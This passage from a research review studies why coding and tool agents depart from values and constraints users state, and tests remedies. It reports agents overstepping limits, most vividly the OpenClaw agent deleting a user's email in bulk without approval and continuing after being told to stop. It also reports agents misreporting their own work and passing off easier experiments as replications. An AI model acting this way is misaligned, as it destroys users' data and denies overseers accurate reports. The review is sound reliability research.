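| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
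| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Constraint violations are the largest group, but most of Tang and colleagues' examples concern how the agent should work. Agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, marked tasks as done without approval, or turned a one-column database change into a full migration. Wrong numbers would also belong in this group, but Tang and colleagues did not count these separately.

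Constraint violations were more frequent per turn in editors, although they made up a larger share of episodes on the command line. The researchers found about 13 episodes per 100 turns in editors and about 5 on the command line. Multiplying by the shares in the table gives roughly 4 constraint violations per 100 turns in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks on the command line, so the comparison could be different per hour of agent work.

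Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations made up a growing share of the episodes, both in editors and on the command line. But the total number of episodes per turn fell, so violations may have become less common. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns while the share of constraint violations rose from 30 to 45 percent, violations would have fallen from 3 to 2.25 per 100 turns. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obedience to a developer's constraints, because tests can measure working code more easily. That would explain why other failures shrank faster, but the agents and the tasks people gave them also changed during those months.

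The abstract reports that 91 percent of visible resolutions required the developer to correct the agent, meaning that the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. This figure covers only the 1,504 episodes, 9 percent of the total, in which the log shows how the problem ended. In another 3 percent of these episodes, the agent fixed the problem without an objection, and in the rest the developer took over. The study's design also raises the figure, because an agent that notices its own mistake, such as a wrong timeout, and fixes it before the developer objects will usually not appear in the data.

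### Two other ways of counting

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a growing public collection of almost 18,000 sessions. An earlier release supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, so it isn't independent evidence, but it reports different measures. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in 46 percent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 percent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent.

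Baumann and colleagues found that users objected in nearly half of all turns, while Tang and colleagues found only about 5 failures per 100 turns on the command line. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined what they counted. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection or report of a failure. A user who asks for a blue button, sees it and then asks for a green one might count as correcting the agent, even though the agent did as it was told. Tang and colleagues required evidence that the agent had departed from an instruction or an intention, and could treat several complaints about one problem as a single episode.

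A third count comes from inside Meta. In *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026), the researchers read hundreds of agent runs that employees had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the failures into categories. Language models then looked for each category in about 42,800 ordinary runs from five weeks of use. They flagged 29 percent of the runs for at least one failure:

- did not follow instructions, 16 percent
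- tool call failures, 14 percent
- unrequested changes, 7 percent
- infinite loops, 5 percent

These classifiers don't depend on a complaint, so they could in principle catch an error the user never noticed. But besides ignored constraints, the first category also includes answers only loosely related to the request, missing details, failure to take in feedback, and overlong explanations. The rate was 19 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13 percent with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

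One run at Meta looks a lot like an override. A user asked the agent to review code with the `review_code` tool in its "thorough" mode. The agent instead collected the changes and read the code itself, which is how many agents would review code without further instructions. It used the right tool after Meta's monitoring system repeated the instruction, so it was able to comply. It's unclear from the run whether the agent had lost track of the request or had let a habit outweigh it.

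### Why these counts don't isolate overrides

Tang and colleagues tried to label causes. One label, "default-driven override", applies when an agent follows its trained habits or general good practice against a stated preference. GPT-5.4 assigned this label to 2.4 percent of the episodes (about 390) and "context loss" to 4.3 percent.

The 2.4 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate of overrides. Two human experts chose the same cause for 65 of 100 sampled episodes, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer for 72. A sample of that size would contain only two or three default-driven overrides, too few to tell how accurate this label is. If GPT-5.4 wrongly gave the label to just 1 percent of the other episodes, about 160 of the 390 would be mistakes.

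The definitions also overlap. Suppose a developer complains that the agent wrote a 30-second timeout two hours after being told to use 47 seconds. An annotator could label this a default-driven override because 30 is a common value. "Context loss" also fits, because it covers any conflict with an earlier decision, whether the agent forgot the decision or didn't consult it. A third option is "instruction-following failure", which covers violations with no evident mechanism. That label accounts for 36 percent of all episodes, and GPT-5.4 classified another 27 percent as having no cause identifiable from the log.

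Even in some episodes labelled as default-driven, the user hadn't stated a value for the agent to replace. In one, the agent joined two commands with the typical `&&` on a Windows system that didn't accept it. The developer had only asked for the latest code to go live and had said nothing about the type of command line.

Better annotators would solve only part of this problem. None of the three studies reran a session without the user's instruction to get a baseline, or copied a session at the point of failure to check whether the agent could still state the user's value.

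The studies by Tang and colleagues and by Baumann and colleagues may also miss errors that users never complained about, such as a timeout of 30 that passes the tests but isn't the value the user stated. SWE-chat includes the agents' tool calls and the resulting code changes, so researchers could use it to look for these errors. They could extract every exact number, name and version that users stated, find the later edits where each one applied, and list the mismatches whether or not anyone objected. For each mismatch, they could then rerun the step without the instruction to see whether the wrong value was the model's default.

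### Library versions that agents choose

Several recent studies measured which version of a software library a model writes when nobody specifies one. Versions are easy to check because anyone can look up which releases exist and when they came out.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran two coding agents three times on each of 60 short tasks, such as setting up a project for heavy numerical calculations. The prompts never mentioned a library or a version. The researchers called a choice stale if it excluded the latest release. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 made a stale choice in 42 of the 146 runs in which it declared the expected library (29 percent). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39 percent).

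| Where the library comes from | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated build steps) | 30 of 30 stale | 30 of 30 stale |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The differences mostly come from whether the agent looked up the version. For Go, Rust, JavaScript and Python, the agents usually ran a command that fetches the latest release and records it. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typed versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. For Maven, Opus checked the official index in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. In all three runs of one Java task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of a testing library whose latest release was 6.1.3.

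The agents chose some stale versions deliberately, not out of habit. For example, both picked an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7, because newer releases would not work there.

Models without such tools show the underlying preference more directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to solve 1,000 Python problems from the programming site Stack Overflow and to name the library versions their code needed. The models mostly chose a few popular releases, which came out 9 to 31 months before each model's training data ended. The models had presumably seen newer releases, so the typical value here is the version that appears more often in existing code rather than the newest one the model knows.

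All ten models converged on the same small set of releases, so a second model checking the code might not notice a substituted version. Between 37 and 56 percent of the tasks with specified versions included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw.

Neither study measured overrides, because the user hadn't stated a version for the model to replace. They measured the prior, meaning the versions the agents choose when given no instruction. An override test needs that measurement and a version stated by the user. GitHub Actions would suit such a test especially well, because both agents chose an outdated version in every run. An experimenter could tell the agent early in a session to use version 6 of a build step, let it work for two hours, ask for a second build file, and count how often the agent uses version 4 instead.

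In a second set of runs in the YUL study, a program blocked every stale version and told the agent which one to use instead. Opus switched to the latest release in all 29 GitHub Actions runs that had started with a stale one, and DeepSeek did so in 27 of 29. A value supplied at the moment of writing can therefore override even a very consistent prior. But the program kept rejecting stale versions until the agent complied, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would follow a user's instruction that nothing enforces.

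### Writing code for a version the user specified

In another kind of test, the user does specify library versions, and the model has to write code that runs with them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, listed the exact versions of all the relevant Python libraries in each task and ran the model's code with those versions installed. GPT-4.1-mini solved 28 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 24 percent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88 percent on HumanEval+, a common test of short functions where library versions don't matter.

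Two other explanations account for this result at least as well as the idea that models ignore stated versions. The tasks are harder than those in HumanEval+ in other ways, so some of the failures would have occurred with any version. A model may also never have learned how a library worked four years ago. If so, it writes the modern code because it has no alternative, not because its prior overrode the stated version.

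In a follow-up test, the researchers added relevant documentation to the prompt for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. This should have helped if the model only lacked information, but its score rose only from 14.6 to 15.2 percent, or about two more tasks out of 335. A strong habit could explain the small gain. However, the model also copied unsuitable examples from the documentation, and a model of this size may be unable to use what it reads.

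Models did much better when they received working code for one set of versions and had to adapt it to another. GPT-4.1-mini solved 53 percent of those tasks and DeepSeek-V3 solved 66 percent. Existing code probably helps in several ways, such as showing the model an approach that needs only small changes. To tell whether a model doesn't know the older form of a function or is overriding the version the user stated, a test would have to include only functions whose older form the model can describe when asked, then compare its code with and without the stated version.

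In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyse one failure of this kind in detail. An agent with web search had to repair a project that used an old release of Django (2.2 or 3.x), a framework for building websites. The agent could have checked the installed version with one command. Instead, it assumed version 5.2, searched the web for information about that version, and changed a setup function from one type of method to another. The change was incompatible with the older Django, and the tests failed.

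The agent assumed a Django version when it could have checked. The correct version was in the project's files and installed packages, but no user had stated it in the conversation. If the agent never read those files, its context contained nothing for the assumption to override. The right remedy would be for the agent to check the environment before editing, rather than for a user to repeat an instruction. The agent also assumed a release that was too new, which is the opposite of the error in the version audits.

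### Substitutions that come from elsewhere

An agent can replace what the user asked for with something more ordinary even when its prior has little influence. In *SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), twelve models searched commercial databases through tools. One car-search tool described a setting as "Vehicle condition: used or new." When the user wanted certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars inspected and guaranteed by a dealer, all 23 calls set the condition to "used". The tool returned 21 cars and no error, so nothing indicated that the search was too broad.

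The tool's description explains the change from "certified pre-owned" to "used" better than a prior does. The database accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars, `cpo`, but the description left it out, and the models picked the closest option it listed. An investigator looking only at the result might blame a prior, because "used" is the more common word. Across all the tasks for this tool and one from another company, 23 of 179 calls weakened the request in this way. When the researchers declared the full lists of accepted values in the tools' definitions, none of 176 calls did. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases, but they have released the record of every call.

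The user's value can also be lost after the model has written it. In the same study, one database for finding people required company size in the form "51,200". When the agent sent the right range as "51-200", the database ignored the filter without reporting it and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter.

An agent asked to replicate research may run an easier experiment than the one specified. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers. One target was the 79.42 percent accuracy that a particular model reached on a set of satellite images with 16 training examples per category. An agent that tested a smaller model, or only some of the images, could report a similar number without having reproduced the result. An auditing model therefore checked what each agent had run against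 the specified experiment, and gave a score of zero if the agent presented a substitute as the real result.

A swap like this resembles an override because the agent replaces specified details with others, but the likely reason is different. The swap saves work or makes success easier, whereas a timeout of 30 takes as much effort to write as 47. An agent that takes shortcuts should return to the specified experiment when that becomes the option requiring the least work, but an agent following a prior should keep choosing the usual set-up even when it requires more work.

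A third possibility in this benchmark is that the agents misread the paper. They were given the target result without its detailed settings and had to find those in the paper. Lack of computing time explains little, since failed attempts used only 29 percent of the allowed time on average.

### Values that look impossible to the model

The clearest real examples of an agent replacing a value it can see with one it learned in training involve things newer than the training data. In these cases the agent often writes down its reasons, so an investigator can see that it read the value and rejected it.

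In the YUL study, DeepSeek suspected an attack in 11 of the 60 runs on GitHub Actions and Maven tasks after a message from the blocking program instructed it to use a recent release. In one, it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be a prompt injection (text planted in a tool's output to hijack an agent). In other runs, it checked the suggestion against the official source and accepted it.

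Some suspicion was reasonable, because the suggestion did not come from the user and OpenCode didn't identify its source. An agent that never doubted a tool's output would also be easier to attack. In the failed runs, the agent's mistake was to treat its memory as proof that a release didn't exist when it could have checked. Opus received the same suggestions in Claude Code without voicing any doubt. Claude Code labels such messages and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user. Sharma and colleagues think this explains why Opus voiced no doubt, although the two set-ups also used different models.

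Names of AI models cause the same problem, because a model's training data ends before its successors come out. Tang and colleagues report agents that refused to use models available to the developer, such as `gpt-oss:20b`, because the agents' knowledge was out of date. Of the examples they give for their default-driven label, this is the closest to an override of a stated value, since the developer had specified a name and the agent preferred what it had learned. It probably belongs with rejected values, because an agent that believes a model doesn't exist is refusing for a reason unrelated to how common the name is.

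A model can also replace the current date with the one it expects. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported on X that Google's Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles as evidence, it replied that he had faked them. It accepted the date after he turned on its web search, which he had left off. Asking for evidence was reasonable, since a date is a factual claim, but the model dismissed the evidence already in its context in favor of the date it expected.

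These cases suggest that repeating a value may not be enough when a model has read it and thinks it's impossible. The model may also need a way to check the value.

### The deleted inbox

The best-known incident involving compaction happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. By her account on X, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk and kept going after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her computer and shut it down.

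Yue explained that the larger inbox had triggered a compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. If that's right, the agent acted on the remaining goal of tidying the inbox with no instruction to wait left in its context, rather than overriding a constraint it could see.

The explanation is plausible, but the public account doesn't include the summary the agent was working from. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said it did and admitted breaking it. That answer proves little, because her question repeated the instruction. In the inbox experiment described in the last section, deletions also occurred in two sessions whose summaries had kept the constraint, so a deletion after compaction doesn't prove that the constraint was lost.

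A single case like this can show that a failure is possible in ordinary use, with a real inbox and a user who knows the technology well. With complete logs, it could also show which route led to the failure. It can't show how often the failure happens, because people post about an agent that deletes their email and not about the many sessions in which it waits for approval. It also can't show what the agent would have done under slightly different conditions, so researchers had to rebuild the situation and run it 100 times.

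Incident reports are also a poor guide to which values agents replace most often. Yue noticed within minutes because messages were disappearing in front of her. A developer whose agent sets the wrong timeout sees no such sign, and may blame the supplier's server when requests start to fail.

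## Trials of decoding, steering and training methods

When a model can still read a user's stated value but its prior outweighs that value, developers can try to change how the model turns scores into tokens, give part of the prompt more influence, interrupt the model's reasoning or retrain it. None of these methods can restore a value that compaction has removed.

### Amplifying the effect of the context

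Context-aware decoding compares two runs of the same model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, scored each possible next token once with the context and once without it, then combined the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × (score with context) − α × (score without context)

With α at 0, this is ordinary decoding. A higher α favours tokens that the context makes more likely.

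In the timeout example, the prior favours 30 over 47 by 20 to 1, and the user's message multiplies the odds of 47 by some factor F. The second run leaves out the message, so it contains only the prior. The adjusted odds of 47 against 30 are then:

odds of 47 = F^(1 + α) / 20

If F is 1,000 and α is 1, the method raises the odds from 50 to 1 to 50,000 to 1. It matters more when the message has lost influence. If F is 50, ordinary decoding writes 47 with a probability of 0.71, and the method raises that to 0.99. The chance of 40 correct uses in a row, again assuming independence, rises from one in 700,000 to 73 percent.

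MemoTrap, one of the tests Shi and colleagues used, resembles a user's instruction. For example, the model has to write a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early" instead of the usual "never". With α at 1, the share of correct endings rose from 26 to 51 percent for LLaMA-30B and from 82 to 89 percent for the largest FLAN-T5 model, which had instruction training. Current models probably have less room to improve on such short prompts.

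### Letting the disagreement set the strength

Context-aware decoding with a fixed α can lower accuracy when the context and the model's memory agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama3-8B. The method raised accuracy from 48 to 78 percent on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, but cut it from 86 to 40 percent on trivia questions with ordinary passages.

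The losses occur because a correct answer that the model already knows is likely in both runs, so it gains little from the comparison, while other tokens can gain a lot. Suppose a user asks for the usual 30-second timeout and mentions that the server sometimes takes 20 seconds to answer. With the message, the model might give 30 a probability of 0.97 and 20 a probability of 0.02. Without the message, those probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.001. Setting α to 1 would then raise the probability of 20, the wrong answer, to about 0.28.

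AdaCAD reduces this risk by choosing α separately for each token. It sets α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs, which is 0 when their probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no likely token in common:

α = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

P and Q are the probabilities with and without the context, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. With this rule, Llama3-8B scored 62 percent on NQ-Swap and 83 percent on the trivia questions. The rule prevented most of the damage on the trivia questions but lost about half of the gain on NQ-Swap.

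For the timeout, the three methods give these probabilities of writing 47, if we ignore all values other than 30 and 47:

| Factor from the user's message | Ordinary decoding | Fixed α of 1 | Adaptive α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1 (message removed) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The adaptive version helps least when the message has little influence left, because the message then barely changes the probabilities, which makes α small. It would therefore do little for a value that the model barely retrieves.

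### When the document is wrong

Amplification also strengthens false information. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, measured this harm by keeping each question the same and changing only the accompanying facts, which came from the public database Wikidata. They scored results as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no points for declining to answer.

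When the facts it was given were right, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.8 with AdaCAD, up from 55.7. In 267 cases where the facts were wrong but the model could answer correctly without them, it gave a wrong answer 20 percent of the time with ordinary decoding, 48 percent with context-aware decoding and 70 percent with AdaCAD. The share of right answers stayed between 11 and 13 percent with all three methods, so amplification mostly turned cautious non-answers into errors.

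AdaCAD can't avoid this because the divergence measures how much two sources disagree, not which one is right. When the facts were wrong, its average α was 0.375 if the model's own answer was correct and 0.367 if it was not.

Pham Van and Tran show that the value of any fixed rule depends on how often the context is right. If π is the share of contexts that are right, then:

expected score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

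For documents from a web search, π may be well below 1, and the second term can cancel the gain. A user's parameter can't be false, so π is close to 1, and the losses on altered documents are weak evidence about that case.

Amplification could still make an agent less likely to question a mistyped value or a library version that doesn't exist. It would also have to apply only to the user's message, because the rest of an agent's context includes web pages and tool output that may be wrong or malicious.

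### Changing the comparison

The second run can use an altered prompt instead of leaving the context out. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, compared the full prompt with two altered versions. One contained an unrelated passage, and the other told the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The strength was 0.5 for the comparison with the unrelated passage and 1 for the comparison with the instruction.

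These are average scores for six open models with up to 14 billion weights:

| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Two comparisons | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The new method kept most of the gain without the loss on ordinary passages. In one example, the passage gave 1960 as a year the US hockey team won the Olympics. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding and with two comparison methods, but context-aware decoding changed its answer to "not provided".

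A separate test on MemoTrap is more relevant to stated values. Ordinary decoding produced the requested ending 66 percent of the time. Comparing the prompt with one that had no instruction raised this to 69 percent, and comparing it with one that requested a different ending raised it to 72 percent.

For the timeout, the second run could contain the user's whole message with 47 changed to 12. The supplier's 40-second response time would then appear in both runs, so comparing them would strengthen the 47 but not the 40. However, the software would need a way to identify which number to change.

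A firmer instruction to follow the passage even if it contradicted the models' knowledge also raised NQ-Swap scores, by 3.4 points with ordinary decoding. The two comparisons added another 6.5 points but required 3.1 times as much generation time.

### Raising attention to the prompt

Tian and Zhang (2024) apply a similar idea to code in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. They first measured attention in the last layer of five code models. The share of attention on the user's prompt fell as the models wrote more code, which fits the dilution described earlier.

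PASTA, an earlier method, edits attention directly in selected heads. Finding suitable heads takes about 1,000 training examples for each task. Tian and Zhang instead run the model a second time with part of the prompt hidden behind placeholder tokens, then amplify the difference:

adjusted score = ω × (score with full prompt) + (1 − ω) × (score with part hidden)

If ω equals 1 + α, this is the formula for context-aware decoding. An ω of 1.25, the value that worked across all their tests, corresponds to an α of only 0.25. In the weaker timeout case, where F is 50, that α would raise the probability of 47 from 0.71 to 0.87.

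A DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion weights improved the most, from solving 76 percent of the short Python tasks in HumanEval to solving 89 percent. The version with 33 billion weights improved from 82 to 86 percent. On two harder benchmarks, the average gains were under 2 points. In a direct comparison, PASTA gained 1.2 points and took 49 seconds per task, including its setup, while anchoring gained 7.7 points and took 10 seconds.

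Some of the gain may come from the model getting a second attempt, since the method was used only after the model's first program failed a test. When no tests were available and the method ran from the start, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points.

Gains were larger for longer prompts, averaging 11.7 points for the longest third of HumanEval prompts and 1.1 points for the shortest third. Less dilution could explain this, but the models also had more room to improve on the longest prompts, where they started at 31 percent, compared with 74 percent on the shortest. All of these prompts are far shorter than an agent's session.

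Anchoring the whole task description worked better than anchoring only the words that programmers had marked as important (5.5 against 3.7 points). For an agent, anchoring the user's full sentence about the timeout might therefore work better than anchoring the number alone. The tests measured how many programs passed, so they don't show how many of the repaired errors were overrides.

### Interrupting the reasoning

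A model that reasons at length can return to a familiar solution partway through, which leaves time to intervene. Lee and colleagues, who had removed faulty items from ReasoningTrap, used the remaining problems to test a method called STARS. It works in three steps:

1. It measures how far the model's internal state moves with each new token and looks for unusually large jumps.
2. It checks whether the jump reverses the direction of the previous movement.
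3. If so, it inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that tells it to check its new direction against the problem. If the state resembles one at an earlier reversal, the sentence instead warns that the reasoning is going in circles.

The researchers compared STARS with a fixed warning in the prompt, "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret." The table shows accuracy in percent on the 52 altered mathematics problems and on ordinary problems from the 2025 AIME competition. The two DeepSeek models are small and were trained on the output of a larger reasoning model.

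| Model and problems | No help | Warning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, altered | 46.5 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, ordinary | 22.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, altered | 48.1 | 47.7 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, ordinary | 39.3 | 38.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, altered | 56.5 | 67.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 70.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 |

On the altered problems, STARS scored higher than the warning with the DeepSeek models, but the warning scored much higher with Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three. These differences are uncertain because one problem is worth almost 2 points and scores typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs.

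STARS also improved scores on ordinary problems, where the familiar method is usually right, and it helped Qwen3-4B more on these than on the altered problems. Much of its benefit may therefore come from breaking up unproductive reasoning in general rather than from preventing overrides. With DeepSeek 7B, it cut the average reasoning length on altered puzzles from about 9,600 to 5,400 tokens.

STARS is also limited because it reacts to sudden changes in the model's state, and Lee and colleagues found that it can't help when a model finishes without one. For example, an agent that routinely writes a 30-second timeout may show no sign of conflict, so STARS may not intervene. STARS also sometimes reinforced a mistake, typically when the prior was especially strong.

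Jang and colleagues also gave hints to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Besides the AIME gains reported earlier, the hints raised its score on altered MATH500 problems from 35 percent to between 38 and 47 percent. No hint lowered its score on the original AIME or MATH500 problems by more than about 1 point. Cutting the reasoning short again did more harm, lowering the score on the original MATH500 problems from 88 to 69 percent.

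### Training on conflicts with memory

Retraining changes the weights, so the model needs no second run when it is in use. One common method takes questions the model can answer from memory, alters the accompanying passages to support different answers, and trains the model to give the passage's answer. Reinforcement learning can use the same material: the model writes several answers, software rewards those that match the passage, and training makes similar answers more likely.

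If the passage is always right in training, the model may learn to follow any passage. Training also needs examples in which the passage is irrelevant or the instruction tells the model to use what it knows. Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem without retraining, where repeating the passage in the prompt made models perform worse when they had to use their own knowledge. DisentQA, a 2023 system that Pham Van and Tran describe, trains a model to give both the passage's answer and the answer from its own knowledge.

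Pham Van and Tran also tested TCR, which trains a fixed preference between context and memory. It scored 17.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 27.5 for ordinary decoding, averaged over questions where the facts in the context were right, missing, wrong or contradictory. That average includes many contexts a model should not follow, so it doesn't show how such training would affect how well a model follows a user's settings.

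Sun and colleagues found that language models used as judges were biased when a passage contradicted what they had learned. If a judge that assigns the reward has the same prior as the agent, it might mark an unusual but correct value as wrong. For a timeout of 47, an ordinary program could avoid this problem by checking whether the code contains that number.

### Training an answer to follow a number

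Tan and colleagues found that models respond too weakly to the lengths stated in video questions. They then trained a vision-language model with 3 billion weights to respond fully to those lengths, without giving it any correct answers.

They first asked the untrained model a question with the real lengths. Then they multiplied the lengths by factors from 0.05 to 20 and trained the model to multiply its first answer by the same factor. If its first answer was 38.4 cm per second, the target for lengths multiplied by 20 was 768 cm per second, even if 38.4 was wrong.

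The model gave usable answers to 338 of 400 questions about simulated videos, and training on those answers took 32 minutes on a laptop. The table shows results on new simulated videos and on QuantiPhy, a separate benchmark that includes real footage. As before, a slope of 1 is a full response. Accuracy is a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for close answers, averaged over the scales.

| Training | Slope, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Slope, QuantiPhy | Accuracy, QuantiPhy |
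|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 20.8 | 0.33 | 17.1 |
| Own answers, rescaled | 0.94 | 30.0 | 0.57 | 23.4 |
| Correct answers, rescaled | 0.92 | 34.8 | 0.69 | 23.9 |

The slope also stayed high at scales the researchers hadn't used in training. But on QuantiPhy, the model became 5.3 points less accurate when the lengths were half their real size. Near the usual scale, a prior about the size of familiar objects helps, and training the model to rely on it less can reduce accuracy.

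A control experiment shows how ordinary training can strengthen a prior. When Tan and colleagues trained the model on correct answers using only the real lengths, its accuracy at that scale rose by 9.4 points, but its slope fell from 0.66 to 0.18. The model could do well by learning typical magnitudes and relying less on the stated ones. Coding agents could learn a similar habit if nearly all the timeouts stated in their training tasks are common ones. Varying the stated values, and changing the correct output to match, would remove that shortcut.

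The method suits quantities an agent has to calculate, such as a deadline for three attempts, better than numbers it only has to copy. It also teaches a model to be consistent rather than correct, so the model can respond perfectly to changes in scale and still be wrong by the same factor every time. Tan and colleagues trained only one small model.

### Access to the model and use in long sessions

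Someone who uses an agent through a commercial service can add a warning to the prompt but usually can't apply the other methods.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD | Token probabilities | A second run, and errors when the context is wrong |
| Two comparisons | Token probabilities | 3.1 times the generation time |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | Token probabilities and a way to hide tokens | 27 percent more time when used after failed tests |
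| PASTA | Attention inside the model | A separate search for suitable heads |
| STARS | Internal states | Calibration for each model |
| Warning in the prompt | None | A few extra tokens, with mixed results |
| Training | Weights, or a provider's training service | A training run and possible loss of correct recall |

Steering a model along the direction that controls how much it relies on context also requires access to its internal states. Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which may be too few for an exact comparison. The company that runs the model has full access and could build any of these methods into its product.

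None of these trials used a long agent session. The longest outputs were solutions to single mathematics problems, and these solutions averaged about 21,000 tokens for Qwen3-4B. Lee, Park and Lim leave open how to build the comparison when the relevant text is spread over several turns.

That is difficult in a coding session. Once the agent has written 47 in the first file, the second run still contains that 47 even without the user's message, so the comparison strengthens only what the message adds beyond it. The software also has to identify which instructions still apply. If the user has since changed the timeout to 60 seconds, strengthening the original message could bring back the 47.

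## Trials of reminders, pinned constraints and verification

Most of the methods in the last section require access to the model, but other remedies change only the text an agent reads or what its tools accept. A user can repeat the 47-second timeout, an application can store it outside the conversation, and a program can reject any file that contains a different number. Rejecting files relies much less on the model than reminding it does, because after a reminder the agent still has to read the 47, recognise where it applies and write it.

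### Repeating a rule

Gamage tested eight formatting rules over 25 turns and recommends repeating them at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on compliance with one rule, the ban on bullet points. Gamage drew straight lines between the measured points and estimated that compliance would fall below 50 percent at turn 7.1 for Qwen and turn 10.6 for Mistral.

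Gamage writes that repetition "restores compliance", but this is a prediction, since no session in the study included a repeated rule. The intervals between reminders also look too long, since Qwen was using bullet points in about half of its reports by turn 7. In the sessions with 20 extra tool descriptions, it was breaking the ban on bullet points in most reports at turn 5, so a first reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

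Reminders should help if later text has weakened the rule's influence. They may help less if the model is imitating its own earlier bullet points, because those stay in the context after the reminder.

The inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* tested a reminder. The researchers reused the 20 summaries and the mailbox, but added "don't act until I tell you to" to the first message after compaction. Agents deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder.

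In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight messages. Both agents seem to have registered that they needed approval, so a missing instruction doesn't explain these failures. The researchers also gave the reminder only once, and sessions could continue until the context had grown back to 100,000 tokens, so the reminder may have been far back in the context by the time of some deletions.

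Repeating a constraint before compaction makes it more likely to survive. In chats of 100,000 tokens, most of the gain came within the first 10 statements, with little more after about 30. Few users would state a timeout ten times, but a developer can put a reminder in the summary prompt. A short added instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern later replies, and to state each one explicitly, raised retention in these chats from 1 to 25 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen3-30B, though the summaries still lost most of the constraints.

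### Reciting and gathering instructions

Recitation means having the model quote the relevant text before it acts, which puts the 47 close to where the agent will write it. Du and colleagues found that small models could recite problems they then failed to solve. They also tested recitation with GPT-4o, and reciting the relevant facts first raised its scores on RULER, a public test of long inputs, by up to 4 percent.

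An agent would have to know what to recite. The prompt "Quote what I said about timeouts, then write the file" points the model to the 47, but a user who remembers to include it could just as easily repeat the number. A standing instruction to quote everything relevant before each edit leaves the model to decide what is relevant.

Having a model recite the user's values may help little when its prior outweighs a value it has already retrieved. In the air pollution problem described earlier, GPT-5.5 named the coefficients it had been told to use, then calculated with a different set.

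Users can also gather scattered requirements into one message. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, putting all the details in one message recovered most of the accuracy that models lost when the details arrived one at a time. Restating everything at the end of the conversation helped less, perhaps because the model's earlier attempts were still in the context. The gathered requirements therefore probably work better in a new session.

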